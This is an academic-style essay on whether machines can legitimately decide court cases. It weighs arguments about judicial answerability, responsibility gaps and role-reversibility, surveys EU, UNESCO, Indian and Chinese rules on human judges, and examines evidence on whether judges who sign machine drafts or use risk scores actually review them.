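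Judges interviewed for research reported in Village Magazine describe their work in similar terms. One said that nobody else would write any part of the judge's judgments, and that the judge would still read the cases even with an assistant's analysis of them. Another remark was that judges get the job partly because they can see when logic is leading them somewhere they should not go. These are self-descriptions, and judges may work differently on a busy day. Still, the remarks suggest that some judges, and not only philosophers, see commitment to the particular decision as part of the job.

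### Plato's two doctors

Tasioulas opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* that compares two kinds of doctor. The doctor who treats slaves is usually a slave himself. He learned by trial and error, neither gives nor listens to any account of the illness, and prescribes "with all the arrogance of a tyrant" before rushing off to the next patient. The free doctor studies the causes of disease and talks to his patients and their friends. He learns from them, teaches them what he can, and prescribes nothing until the patient consents.

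Plato used the comparison to argue that laws should begin with preambles explaining their purpose, so that they persuade people as well as command them. Tasioulas applies it to courts, likening the slave doctor's method to that of a machine-learning system trained on many past cases, and the free doctor's to that of a good judge, who treats the parties as partners in working out what the law requires. The slave doctor might cure just as many people, but his patients would still have reason to feel that he treated them as bodies to be fixed.

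The comparison was more convincing in 2021 than it is now. A current language model will explain a diagnosis or a ruling for as long as anyone asks and will respond to each objection, which few overworked judges can do. Its manner is much closer to the free doctor's, though its skill may still come from imitation, like the slave doctor's. Plato's passage is also mainly about explanation and consent. A free doctor who had explained everything well could still deny responsibility for the treatment after the patient died, so the contrast supports reciprocity better than it supports answerability.

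It does contain a warning that Tasioulas does not develop. In Plato's city, a patient's status determined which doctor treated them. If a state gave machine judges to people with small claims and human judges to companies with large ones, the people with small claims might reasonably take this as a sign that the state gave them lower standing, even if the machine's rulings were excellent.

### Responsibility as a means to good results

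American federal judges swear to "administer justice without respect to persons" and to treat rich and poor equally. Volokh accepts that an oath could not influence a machine as it does a judge, because a machine has no sense of honour or fear of God. But if its programmers make it ignore the parties' wealth, and tests confirm that it does, he thinks we have everything we wanted from the oath. He likewise sees a judge's sense of responsibility as one of several means to decisions that are fair, sound and cheap to produce.

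Volokh calls this a form of utilitarianism that leaves open what counts as a good result. He compares it to hiring in a philosophy department. Kantians deny that consequences make an act right, but a department of Kantians could still choose whichever hiring procedure would find the best Kantians. The comparison is good, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Tasioulas. If people want a court to provide, among other things, a judge who can answer to them, then a court without one has failed to deliver a result they wanted, however sound its rulings are.

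Tasioulas uses the example of choosing a life partner to show that results in Volokh's sense are not all that matters. We have reason to choose well, but also to make the choice ourselves, even if a parent or a government data analyst would choose better. He dismisses the view that process has no value of its own as "obviously incorrect". That is too quick, because the example is about making one's own decision, and a litigant never decides her own case. He still has to show that it matters whether a person or a machine decides it for her.

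He supports this by arguing that a losing litigant can think the judgment badly wrong and still value the fact that a judge considered the law, reached a view and took responsibility for it. He suggests this is part of why people want their day in court even when they expect to lose. He also cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would herself prefer an algorithm but reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even when they know that the human might make more errors.

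The offenders' preference for a human judge is weak evidence that a judgment needs someone who answers for it, because they may simply hope that a human will be more lenient. A fairer test would ask people to choose between a judge and a machine, knowing that both would impose the same sentence. Some would surely still want the judge, and Volokh would have to call them sentimental. Tasioulas can say that they have noticed something real, though his only proof is the intuition itself.

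Volokh concedes that a judge's character matters at present. Judges decide many motions in a single line, and the parties accept this partly because they trust the judge or her oath. A machine has no character to trust, so he would expect it to justify its rulings in writing far more often. Litigants could be better off as a result. A tenant whose motion fails might well prefer five pages of argument from a machine to one word from a judge who is answerable in principle but will never explain herself.

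In *All Rise for the Honourable Robot Judge?*, Chesterman (2023) thinks that a rational answer is enough for many legal questions. For others, he argues, the answer may matter less than how and why someone reached it and whom the public can hold to account for the consequences. On this view, Volokh is right about a good part of the court's work, and the rest remains in dispute.

### The danger of a judge with a will

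Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that a judge can answer for a decision because she could have decided otherwise, and that this same freedom puts the litigant at her mercy. Volokh does not raise this problem. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree whenever they depend on someone else's arbitrary will. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could change his mind. A judge with discretion has a milder version of this power over everyone in her courtroom.

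They argue that a machine cannot dominate anyone because it has no will of its own. Nobody has to flatter it or worry about its mood. Pettit's test for freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and on this view citizens pass it more easily when no official can decide their case on a whim.

Pettit himself thinks discretion is acceptable under certain conditions. People must be able to contest decisions and punish abuses, they must have good grounds by local standards for trusting the official, and they must have equal influence over laws that rest on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply that all these conditions could hold for a police officer with a vague power to search people on "reasonable suspicion", and people would still be subject to his will. They add that the conditions are hard to meet, especially the one about trust.

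Sparks and Jayaram answer the objection that a machine carries out the will of whoever programmed it. They argue that a public body could control the program as a legislature controls a statute, and that citizens could contest its decisions. They add that even a bad rule lets people know where they stand if it is fixed in advance. Their argument is a serious difficulty for Tasioulas because it starts from the same concern as his, respect for the people whom the law governs. He would presumably answer that a judge who is truly committed to the law is not imposing her own will. That is a fair description of a good judge, but litigants are not guaranteed one.

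Politics makes the difficulty worse. Stern, in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, broadly agrees with Tasioulas, but she notes that some governments now encroach on judicial independence and that even the highest courts in some democracies have become politicised. She writes that it can then be hard to trust that even an ethical judge's reasons reflect everything that led to the decision, and that a machine might have advantages over such a court that it would not have over a truly independent one. But she adds that governments and companies could also influence the software.

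### Designers, officials and the state

If a machine replaces the judge, another person might still answer for its judgments. People choose the machine's training data, its type of model, how to measure its performance and which cases it will handle. Tasioulas calls this "a vitally important point" and agrees that automation would not make human responsibility disappear.

But he distinguishes answering for a system's design from answering for a single decision. The designers owe an account to everyone the system affects, as a group, while the judge owes one directly to the person in front of her.

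Similarly, a minister who appoints a judge answers for the appointment. If the judge turns out to be a drunk, people can ask the minister what went wrong, but nobody thinks the minister decided the judge's cases. When a ministry installs a machine, somebody still answers for that choice, but nobody answers for each ruling as a judge would.

Sparks and Jayaram observe that the further a designer is from a decision, the more easily he can say that he could not foresee it. Sometimes this will be true, and sometimes it will be a poor excuse. They compare the situation to complaining to a clerk who was only following the rules, as was his boss. In a 2019 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Frank Pasquale cites a related warning by Joanna Bryson and two co-authors that companies could use robots with legal personality as "liability shields", so that the robot is blamed for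 what the company set in motion.

Perhaps the state could answer for an automated judgment. It already pays for some judicial errors, as *Köbler* shows, and judges act in its name. But Endicott and Yeung (2021) argue in *The Death of Law?* that a political community can act responsibly only if it empowers and requires officials and institutions to take "demonstrably reasoned action" on its behalf. They call this the principle of public agency. If the state simply orders people to obey whatever a machine produces, it has decided only to give that order. It can explain why it gave the order, but it can say much less about the content of each ruling.

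Endicott and Yeung are mainly concerned that governments could replace general laws with instructions tailored to each person by data analysis and sent to a phone, like a "legal satnav". This would be a more radical change than introducing a machine judge. A machine that applied a published statute and gave legal reasons would be less open to their criticism, because the legislature would still have chosen the rule. They also limit their principle to "certain crucial respects", so it does not forbid every automatic decision.

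A bolder proposal is that the court itself answers for the judgment. Pettit and the philosopher Christian List have argued that an organised group can be an agent in its own right, with views and aims that are not simply those of its members. A court could then answer for a ruling that no single judge would have written, and a defender of automation could treat the machine as part of how the court decides, like its files and rules of procedure.

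This works well for some kinds of responsibility. If an airline's software wrongly refuses a refund, the airline has refused it, and the customer doesn't need to find an employee who made the decision. It works less well for the kind Tasioulas has in mind. The European Court of Justice considered Köbler's claim because 15 people did. If no member of a court has considered the tenant's claim, saying that the court considered it means only that its machine processed the file, and the two sides disagree about whether that counts as considering it.

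### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes a harm or makes a decision for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which is about machines that learn. Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that it is unfair to hold the maker of a learning machine responsible, because the maker cannot predict its behaviour, even in principle. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument in 2007 about autonomous weapons, where the harm might be a war crime.

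*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine can prevent people from holding anyone responsible, or lead them to blame someone who had no control. It also examines when a machine's output can be a reason to believe something if the machine cannot be responsible for it. The paper builds on the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom making a claim involves taking on a duty to defend it. A judicial opinion contains dozens of claims of fact and law. If nobody has taken on the duty to defend them, the parties can still check whether they are true, but cannot rely on anyone's word for them.

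Courts are less exposed to Matthias's problem than battlefields are. A ministry that installs a machine with a known error rate of 8% can't predict which rulings will be wrong, but it knows that some will be. It chose to run that risk and can fairly be held responsible for it. The theory of responsibility gaps also mostly concerns harm, whereas Tasioulas's complaint covers correct judgments too. He says the issue is less a gap than the absence of a particular kind of responsibility that people have reason to value.

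Some philosophers think that responsibility gaps may be harmless or even welcome. John Danaher has argued that certain choices are tragic, because every option wrongs someone, and that whoever makes them bears a moral burden. Handing the choice to a machine could spare people that burden. An example might be a custody dispute between two loving parents who live on different continents. A judge who has to decide several such cases a month may well wish to be relieved of them. But the value that Tasioulas describes belongs to the parents, not the judge, and they might reasonably want the decision to weigh on whoever makes it.

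Peter Königs has asked more generally why a responsibility gap, if one occurs, should worry anyone. This is a good question to ask about courts, because the state seems able to serve the usual practical purposes of holding people responsible if it compensates victims, corrects errors and improves the machine. The remaining reason for worry is Tasioulas's claim that it is more respectful to be judged by someone who can answer for the decision. His argument contains little to compel readers who do not share that intuition.

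A volunteer might also fill a gap. Maximilian Kiener has argued that people can make themselves answerable for harm an AI system has caused by declaring that they take responsibility for it, much as a patient makes an operation permissible by consenting to it. They can do this even after the harm has occurred. A chief justice could announce that she answers for every ruling her court's machine issues, and the tenant would then know whom to complain to.

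Such a declaration would have some value. Prime ministers apologise for injustices that happened before they were born, and the victims' families often value the apology. But the chief justice could not tell the tenant why she had ruled against her, because the chief justice had not decided the case. *The Decision No One Authored*, a self-published preprint, makes this point about AI systems in general. It argues that rules guaranteeing that an outcome can be traced to a human still leave an "answerability gap", because people can take part in a process without any of them making the decision. Someone who volunteers to answer for a ruling can apologise, investigate and order a new hearing, but she can supply the missing decision only by deciding the case herself. With 100,000 rulings a year, the chief justice's declaration would be a formality in nearly all of them.

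### Whether a machine could answer

Tasioulas argues that the idea of commitment does not apply to a machine, because a machine cannot stand back and ask whether to support the legal system or follow its rules. He extends this argument to the more powerful systems that the computer scientist Stuart Russell anticipates. Russell treats intelligence as skill at achieving whatever goal a machine has, so a superintelligent machine could work to make as many paper clips as possible without ever assessing whether they were worth making.

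Language models do not fit that picture very well. They can discuss whether a goal is worth pursuing, refuse an instruction on ethical grounds and change their answer when someone makes a good objection. Whether any of this amounts to a commitment is disputed. A judge's commitment lasts, so people can quote last year's ruling to her and expect her to stand by it or explain why she changed her mind. A model asked to defend a ruling will often do it well, but it may attack the same ruling equally well for the next person who asks, and its developer may replace it before an appeal is heard.

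Those are facts about present systems, and developers could change them. Pasquale raises an objection that better engineering might not resolve. He argues that a robot cannot truly be punished because it feels no dismay at losing its liberty or assets, and that any remorse it displayed would be simulated. This matters for punishment, but answerability is different, since people don't usually require a judge to suffer when they ask her to justify a ruling. A machine that held stable views about the law, acted on them and changed them only for good reasons might qualify as answerable before anyone had settled whether it could feel regret.

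Sparks and Jayaram concede in a footnote that their claims about blame would be false of a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, though they consider this remote. Supporters of such a machine would have to give up the argument that machines are servants who cannot dominate us, because that argument depends on machines having no will. A machine that could commit itself to the law could presumably also decline to, and litigants would then depend on it as they now depend on judges.

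### A judge who could have been the defendant

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a different reason for wanting human judges. They argue that in a democracy the people who make decisions should be vulnerable to decisions of the same kind. A juror who convicts a woman of theft could one day be on trial herself, under the same law and before people like her. The juror can therefore see the verdict as a limit that citizens have placed on themselves, even though someone else must bear it this time. The defendant can see the jury as a group she might have served on.

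"Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment" argues that those who judge should also be liable to be judged, as jurors in criminal trials are. The paper calls this role-reversibility and holds that it has value even if it does nothing for accuracy, because it makes those who judge feel the gravity of what they are doing and makes judgment a form of self-government. It concludes that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, since a machine that cannot go to prison or lose its home is not subject to the kind of judgment it would impose on others.

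Pasquale adds that litigants deserve a hearing from someone who can grasp at a gut level how boring and violent prison is, or how badly a family needs the benefits it is about to lose. This describes judges too favorably. Sparks and Jayaram point out that judges tend to serve for long periods and decide the fate of people much less fortunate and well connected than themselves. A judge with a salary, a pension and a paid-off house is very unlikely to face eviction. If the roles of judge and litigant must really be reversible, much human judging fails that requirement too.

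Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can argue that role-reversibility only requires that the judge might have been born into the defendant's life. Sparks and Jayaram respond by imagining a society that picks some of its children at random to be rulers for life, with wide discretion over the law. Rulers and subjects there could have been in each other's place, but few people would call the rulers' decisions democratic. If role-reversibility comes in degrees, juries have a lot of it and most courts have rather little, so the argument makes a strong case against automating the work of juries but a weak one against automating that of professional judges.

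In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that democracy requires role-reversal when humans judge, but he thinks it serves further ends that a machine might achieve without it. One such end could be restraint, since people who may face a rule themselves are less likely to make it cruel or to apply it only to others. A machine has no social class to favour and no exemption to seek, so it may show restraint without the prospect of changing places.

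In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) trace a line of thought about criminal justice from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca and argue that role-reversal makes mercy possible. They consider mercy central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate, even in principle. A machine can hand down a lighter sentence, so the claim must be that leniency counts as mercy only when it comes from someone who might have needed it. That is a plausible account of what mercy means, though the distinction may not matter to a prisoner who is released two years early.

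Sparks and Jayaram would keep the idea of role-reversal but change the roles. The judge evaluates the defendant, and the defendant can also evaluate the judge. The defendant can criticise the ruling and blame or resent the judge, who may feel that blame or resentment. In a caste system, those at the top judge those at the bottom, who are not supposed to judge them back. People can criticise a machine, but resenting one makes little sense.

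One example is a song Volokh quotes, which Yuliy Kim wrote in 1968 to honour two lawyers who defended Soviet critics of the invasion of Czechoslovakia. The lawyer in the song looks at the judges, with their grey hair, wrinkles and families, and sees "the same kind of people as me". The lawyer thinks people should be ashamed not to understand others like them. This reproach makes sense only because the judges are human and could have done better, but it did nothing to stop the failures of justice that the song laments.

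Sparks and Jayaram are unsure how much weight to put on this. A marriage in which neither partner could resent the other would lack something essential, but a society isn't a marriage, and being able to criticise a machine may be enough. Their version does avoid the problem of the comfortable judge, because she need not share the defendant's life as long as the defendant can hold her to account. This makes role-reversal very similar to answerability.

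### How much the value weighs

Tasioulas expects critics to object that he compares machines with ideal judges, when real judges rationalise, hide behind procedure and ignore the people in front of them. He replies that human judging at least allows for explanation, answerability and reciprocity, so people can hope for them and demand them. This is true, but the possibility is worth less the more rarely it is realised. Stern challenges him by pointing to the public's acceptance of juries, which suggests to her that the trouble with machines may be the total absence of the human and moral framework people associate with justice, rather than a lack of explanation or reciprocity.

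Tasioulas accepts that more consistent decisions and lower costs could outweigh answerability, and that answerability loses some or even all of its value when courts systematically depart from the law or the law itself is grossly unjust. He expects no general verdict for or against machine judges, because the answer for each proposal will depend on the area of law, the values at stake, the money available, and the institutions and culture around the court. His argument therefore does not support the stronger claim that a fully automated judgment can never be legitimate. He also does not say how to measure the loss of answerability, which may differ from person to person. Someone suing for a £300 deposit might gladly give up an answerable judge to get a ruling this month, while someone facing ten years in prison might refuse any such trade.

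## Whether a human signature on a machine's decision is enough

Most courts and lawmakers want both quick rulings and accountable judges, so their usual solution is human sign-off, in which a judge approves the machine's draft. Litigants get their rulings sooner, and a judge still signs them. Few laws need to change, because appeals, judicial discipline and the constitutional provisions that give judicial power to appointed people can stay as they are.

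The compromise answers the responsibility argument only if the judge who signs has really decided the case. The rules require a human judge but are much vaguer about what she must do.

### What the rules require

The best-known rule is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Under Recital 61, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. The binding part is Annex III, which lists "high-risk" uses of AI. Point 8(a) covers systems meant to help judges research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. Courts may use such systems, but developers and users take on extra duties, including some about human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027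 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

The European Commission's guidance page *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies systems that draft judgments as high-risk, along with those that draft decisions in small claims or orders for payment, the procedure that Estonia hoped to automate. But a tool can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions she seems to have missed, without suggesting answers. Whether a tool is high-risk therefore depends largely on whether the judge writes her draft before using it.

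Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A judge must therefore be able to overrule a draft, but the article does not require her to read the file first. Developers can show her a warning on screen, but they cannot reduce her caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act concentrates on developers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

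UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals*, issued on 3 December 2025, state that judges "should not delegate any part of their mandate or rely exclusively on AI systems" (quoted in Odisha Plus, 2025). The ban on exclusive reliance allows a judge to rely heavily on a machine as long as she also relies on something else. But if giving reasons is part of her mandate, the ban on delegation rules out machine-drafted reasons altogether.

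Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, took a similar position in her 2025 report to the General Assembly. *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (Farooqui, 2026) quotes her view that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". That phrase alone could allow a system in which a machine decides first and a human hears appeals. In 2021, the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which represents European lawyers, had called for a human judge "at all stages of the proceedings", which would exclude such a system. Council of Europe guidelines also guarantee access to a human judge and add that the output of generative AI is never binding.

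India and China have comparable rules. In July 2025 the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala barred its district courts from using AI to reach findings or decide cases, and told them to record every use. China's Supreme People's Court said in December 2022 that AI must never replace judges in making rulings, however far the technology advances, and that judges bear the final responsibility. It also gave judges the right to stop using AI at any time. That right matters because the South China Morning Post had reported five months earlier that Chinese judges had to consult an AI system on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its advice.

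### A right to a human judge

If litigants have a legal right to a human judge, the reason for the right should show how much the judge has to do. Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, bases the right to a human judge on the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights. He finds that most elements of the right to a fair trial pose no obstacle to a machine. A machine would probably speed up proceedings, and it would make no difference to legal aid or public hearings.

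Górski doesn't think independence is the obstacle either. Critics argue that a machine cannot be independent of the people who programmed it and chose its data. He replies that independence means freedom from interference in the decision, and that legal training, background and prejudice "program" a human judge too. He concludes that machines with good technical safeguards are no more likely than humans to fail this requirement, although Farooqui cites him for the opposite view, that an algorithm could never be an independent tribunal.

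Górski does find an obstacle in fairness. The European Court of Human Rights requires a court to "hear" the parties, which means properly examining their submissions, arguments and evidence. In *Cupiał v. Poland*, it criticised the Polish courts for making no effort to analyse an issue the applicant had raised. Górski treats this duty as separate from the duty to give reasons, so a court could breach it and still produce a well-written judgment.

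He argues that AI cannot examine a case properly, because it cannot keep up with society's changing sense of what is fair or assess varied evidence whose relevance nobody could define in advance. He also thinks it cannot sense when the courts should step in because the rest of the government has failed. He suggests that simple disputes over unpaid invoices may be an exception. He was writing about the AI of 2023, and his point about evidence is weaker now, since a current language model can read a long file and show where an invoice contradicts a witness.

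The duty to examine a case properly applies to human judges as well, whatever the state of technology. If a judge signs a draft without looking at the tenant's photographs, the tenant's case has not been properly examined, even though a human judge signed the decision. Górski's argument therefore supports sign-off only when the judge properly examines the case before signing.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that there should be a general right of this kind. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines the reasons people give for wanting a human to make many sorts of government decisions, including those on bail and welfare. Huq considers accuracy a poor reason, because a good predictive tool may make fewer mistakes than officials do. The wish to take part and to receive reasons is not enough either, since human officials often offer neither and an automated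 process can provide some of both. The objection that machines treat individuals as members of a group also applies to human officials, who generalise from past cases. Nor does Huq find a general justification in the effects on people outside the case.

Huq proposes an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In the narrow sense, a tool is well calibrated if about 10% of the defendants it gives a 10% risk of missing their court date do miss it. His broader version also deals with discrimination, privacy and due process. Calibration suits predictions, because someone can later check whether the defendant turned up. Much of what judges decide can't be checked this way. For example, no later event will show whether a carpet stain was fair wear and tear.

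Huq's objections also do little to weaken the case for answerability. Someone who agrees with Tasioulas could accept that the machine is more accurate and gives fuller reasons, and still want a person to answer for the ruling. But the objections do make a judge's sign-off harder to defend on other grounds. If the judge is there to catch errors, the court should be able to show that she catches more than she introduces.

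### What a signer must do

Farooqui defines the right to a human judge as a right to final decisions "made or superintended" by human judicial officers. A judge who superintends 30 drafts in a morning might satisfy this definition without making any of the decisions.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had fixed the fees that market agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading their evidence and arguments. The Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, but the person who made the decision had to consider it.

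The case came back to the Court in 1941, after the agents had questioned the Secretary under oath about how he reached his decision and how much of the record he had studied. The Court disapproved and compared the Secretary to a judge, whom nobody may question this way. The person who decides must therefore consider the case, but the losing party usually cannot find out whether he did. *Phillips v. Parlade* similarly ended without anyone establishing whether an AI had written the ruling.

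*Morgan* suggests a reasonable standard for a judge who signs a machine's draft. She need not have written any of it, but she should know the evidence and the main arguments from the file itself, form her own view of who ought to win, and accept the draft's reasons as her own. She also needs enough time and freedom to refuse to sign. She should be able to explain why the tenant lost without consulting the draft or mentioning the machine. It would be an even better sign if she would have rejected an equally polished draft in the tenant's favour.

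### Clerks' drafts and machines' drafts

For generations, judges have signed drafts written by their clerks. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, traces the American practice to Supreme Court Justice Horace Gray, who hired a recent Harvard graduate as a clerk and paid him with his own money. Congress began funding the Court's clerks in 1886. Federal trial judges may now hire two or three clerks and appellate judges four, and clerks' work has grown from taking dictation to research and drafting. Ehrlich, a California lawyer, thinks there is a strong argument that a machine is the next kind of clerk.

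Ehrlich describes a court that already separates drafting from judging. An appeal court in Riverside, California, sends the parties a tentative opinion in every case, usually a month or two before oral argument. Ehrlich has heard the judges there discuss "what the tentative says" as though someone absent had written it, probably because a staff attorney drafted it. The lawyers then attack the draft, and the judges decide whether to adopt, change or reject it. He thinks this court could switch to machine drafts quite easily.

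A judge can adopt an opinion drafted by a machine as her own, just as she can adopt one drafted by a clerk. But a clerk's draft gives her some protection that a machine's draft may not. The clerk has read the file, so at least one person has considered the case. The judge has also worked with him for months and may know, for example, that he is good on contracts but careless about dates. When he doesn't understand an issue, his writing often shows it. A language model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, so the judge gets no such warning.

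A machine can also produce drafts faster than a judge can read them. It can have 200 ready by Monday morning, while a clerk may need three days for one. And if the machine tends to misread a particular statute, it may repeat the error in every courtroom that uses it, whereas one clerk's misunderstanding affects only one judge's cases.

A judge who signs a clerk's draft unread fails the tenant in much the same way as one who signs a machine's draft unread, because nobody appointed the clerk to decide cases. A defender of machine drafting could answer that many judges don't check their clerks' work very carefully either. That may well be true, but it is a criticism of those judges. Courts have used clerks for 140 years, which shows that delegation is familiar, but it may also mean that the profession has long tolerated some judges signing drafts without properly reviewing them.

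### Overtrust and undertrust

A judge can trust a machine too much or too little, errors that Crootof calls overtrust and undertrust. An overtrusting judge approves a recommendation even when the evidence contradicts it or the result is obviously unfair. Over time she may also lose the skill she needs to notice such mistakes, as airline pilots became worse at keeping track of their position after autopilots were introduced. An undertrusting judge ignores good advice, so the court pays for a system that doesn't improve its decisions.

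Undertrust is sometimes a good thing. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system indicated that American missiles were approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it was malfunctioning. His distrust may have prevented a nuclear war. A judge needs trust that matches how reliable the machine is in the kind of case before her. People usually develop such trust through experience, including experience of failures, but Crootof points out that it is hard to let a system fail for practice when someone's liberty is at stake.

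She adds that a mixture of the two errors can be worse than either. If one judge follows the machine's advice and another ignores it, the court may become less predictable than before. When judges face more criticism for departing from a recommendation than for following it, they also have a reason to follow it whether or not they believe it.

Crootof warns that a human in such a system may end up as a figurehead, or as a scapegoat when something goes wrong. She cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. A judge who has five minutes to review each draft could be in this position. The public would know to blame her for a bad ruling, but whoever set the time limit would be partly responsible.

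### How judges respond to risk scores

The best evidence on whether judges defer to machines comes from risk scores in criminal cases. These scores estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and found little sign that judges simply do what the score suggests. Their review used targeted searches and was not exhaustive, and most of the studies are American.

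The strongest study is the first randomised field trial of such a tool, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges received a score from the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American tool, in some cases but not in others. When they had the score, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Yet how often they wrongly predicted that someone would or would not reoffend did not differ significantly between cases with and without the score. The 70% figure measures agreement with the tool rather than deference to it, because judges may have been about to make the same decision anyway.

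Other studies find that judges often override these tools. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a score that Virginia introduced to help judges find low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. They found that its influence on sentencing shrank over time, the opposite of what one would expect from automation bias. The overrides were not always an improvement. Judges departed from the advice in ways that correlated with age, marital status and employment, usually towards leniency, but also to give Black defendants longer sentences.

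A judge who overrides a machine has used her own judgment, but not necessarily well. A study of bail decisions by Victoria Angelova and two co-authors compared 62 judges with an algorithm's recommendations. Some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently by making good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave. In a 2023 version of the paper, about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

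Experiments with members of the public have had similar results. In one, algorithmic advice led participants to change their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw the advice predicted more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. This result weakens the argument that human sign-off reduces errors.

A pooled analysis of 22 field studies suggests a larger effect. It found about 37% lower odds of incarceration and about 15% lower odds of reoffending where officials used risk assessments. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the analysis rated the evidence as weak.

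Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that these findings should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias. That seems right for risk scores, but the review leaves out drafted judgments, which take more work to reject. A judge who receives a risk score still has to decide on bail, and she can reject the score with almost no extra work. A judge who rejects a 12-page draft has to write 12 pages herself, or at least give new instructions and check the result. The draft also comes with arguments for its conclusion, unlike a score. Judges could easily resist scores and still give in to drafts, and these studies cannot rule that out.

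### The rulings withdrawn in 2025

The two American federal rulings withdrawn in July 2025 show how a flawed draft can get past a judge. In one, Judge Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. A lawyer for the company then pointed out in a letter to him that his opinion contained made-up quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Neals later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, although his chambers prohibited it. He had given that instruction only orally and has since put it in writing.

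Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the statute, and the state's lawyers asked for an explanation. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and the order went onto the court's public docket before the usual review. Wingate now requires a second clerk to check every draft and attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

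Neither case is a clear example of automation bias. Both judges described a breakdown in procedure, in which a draft went out before anyone had finished checking it, and neither court had set up a system for machines to propose decisions. But anyone who looked up the citations would have found the mistakes. Lawyers in the cases noticed them after the rulings had come out. A wrong inference from real evidence would have been much harder to spot, especially for a tenant without a lawyer.

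The Fifth Circuit's remarks of February 2026 in the Texas election case, *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, concern appearances as well as substance. Judge Edith Jones wrote that the public must not "perceive that federal judges outsource our judgment to AI tools" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy). Judges can improve that perception by doing more of the work themselves or by talking less about AI. The trial judge drew the criticism because he had spoken openly to a newspaper, so other judges may well learn not to discuss the subject publicly.

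### Thorough review and light review

Suppose a contested case takes a judge three hours to read and consider, and two more to write up. If a machine drafts the decision, she needs perhaps half an hour to check and correct the draft. If she still reads and considers the file herself, the case takes three and a half hours instead of five. That 30% saving is useful, but it would not clear a large backlog. To decide ten times as many cases, she would have to spend only half an hour on each. She could not consider three hours of material in that time, so she would be a judge in name only.

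A machine-written summary of the file does not solve the problem. If the model that drafted the ruling overlooked the tenant's photograph of the carpet, its summary may omit the photograph too, and the judge will see no discrepancy between the draft and the summary. Ehrlich also points out that courts turn to AI because judges and clerks are too busy to write drafts, and they are likely to be too busy to check them as well.

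To save time, a judge could carefully review a random 5% of the machine's rulings and let the rest go out. If the machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 2% of them wrong, 200 rulings are wrong. The judge reads 500 files and, if she misses nothing, finds about ten of the errors. This gives the court a decent estimate of the error rate and perhaps a clue about the cause. The other 190 or so errors stand unless the people affected appeal. Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts* reports that the guidelines include periodic review of how judges use AI, which is a sensible way to supervise a system. But a judge who reviews a sample is responsible for the machine's general performance, much as a designer would be, and has decided only the cases she read.

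A court could also test the reviewers. Airport security software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check whether screeners are paying attention. A court could similarly slip drafts with deliberate mistakes into a judge's queue and stop them before they reached the parties. If she signed most of them, the court would know that her signature meant little. Judges would probably hate this, and some would call it an attack on their independence, but it would provide evidence, now lacking, of whether sign-off works. Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 study and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight such policies expect. He wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

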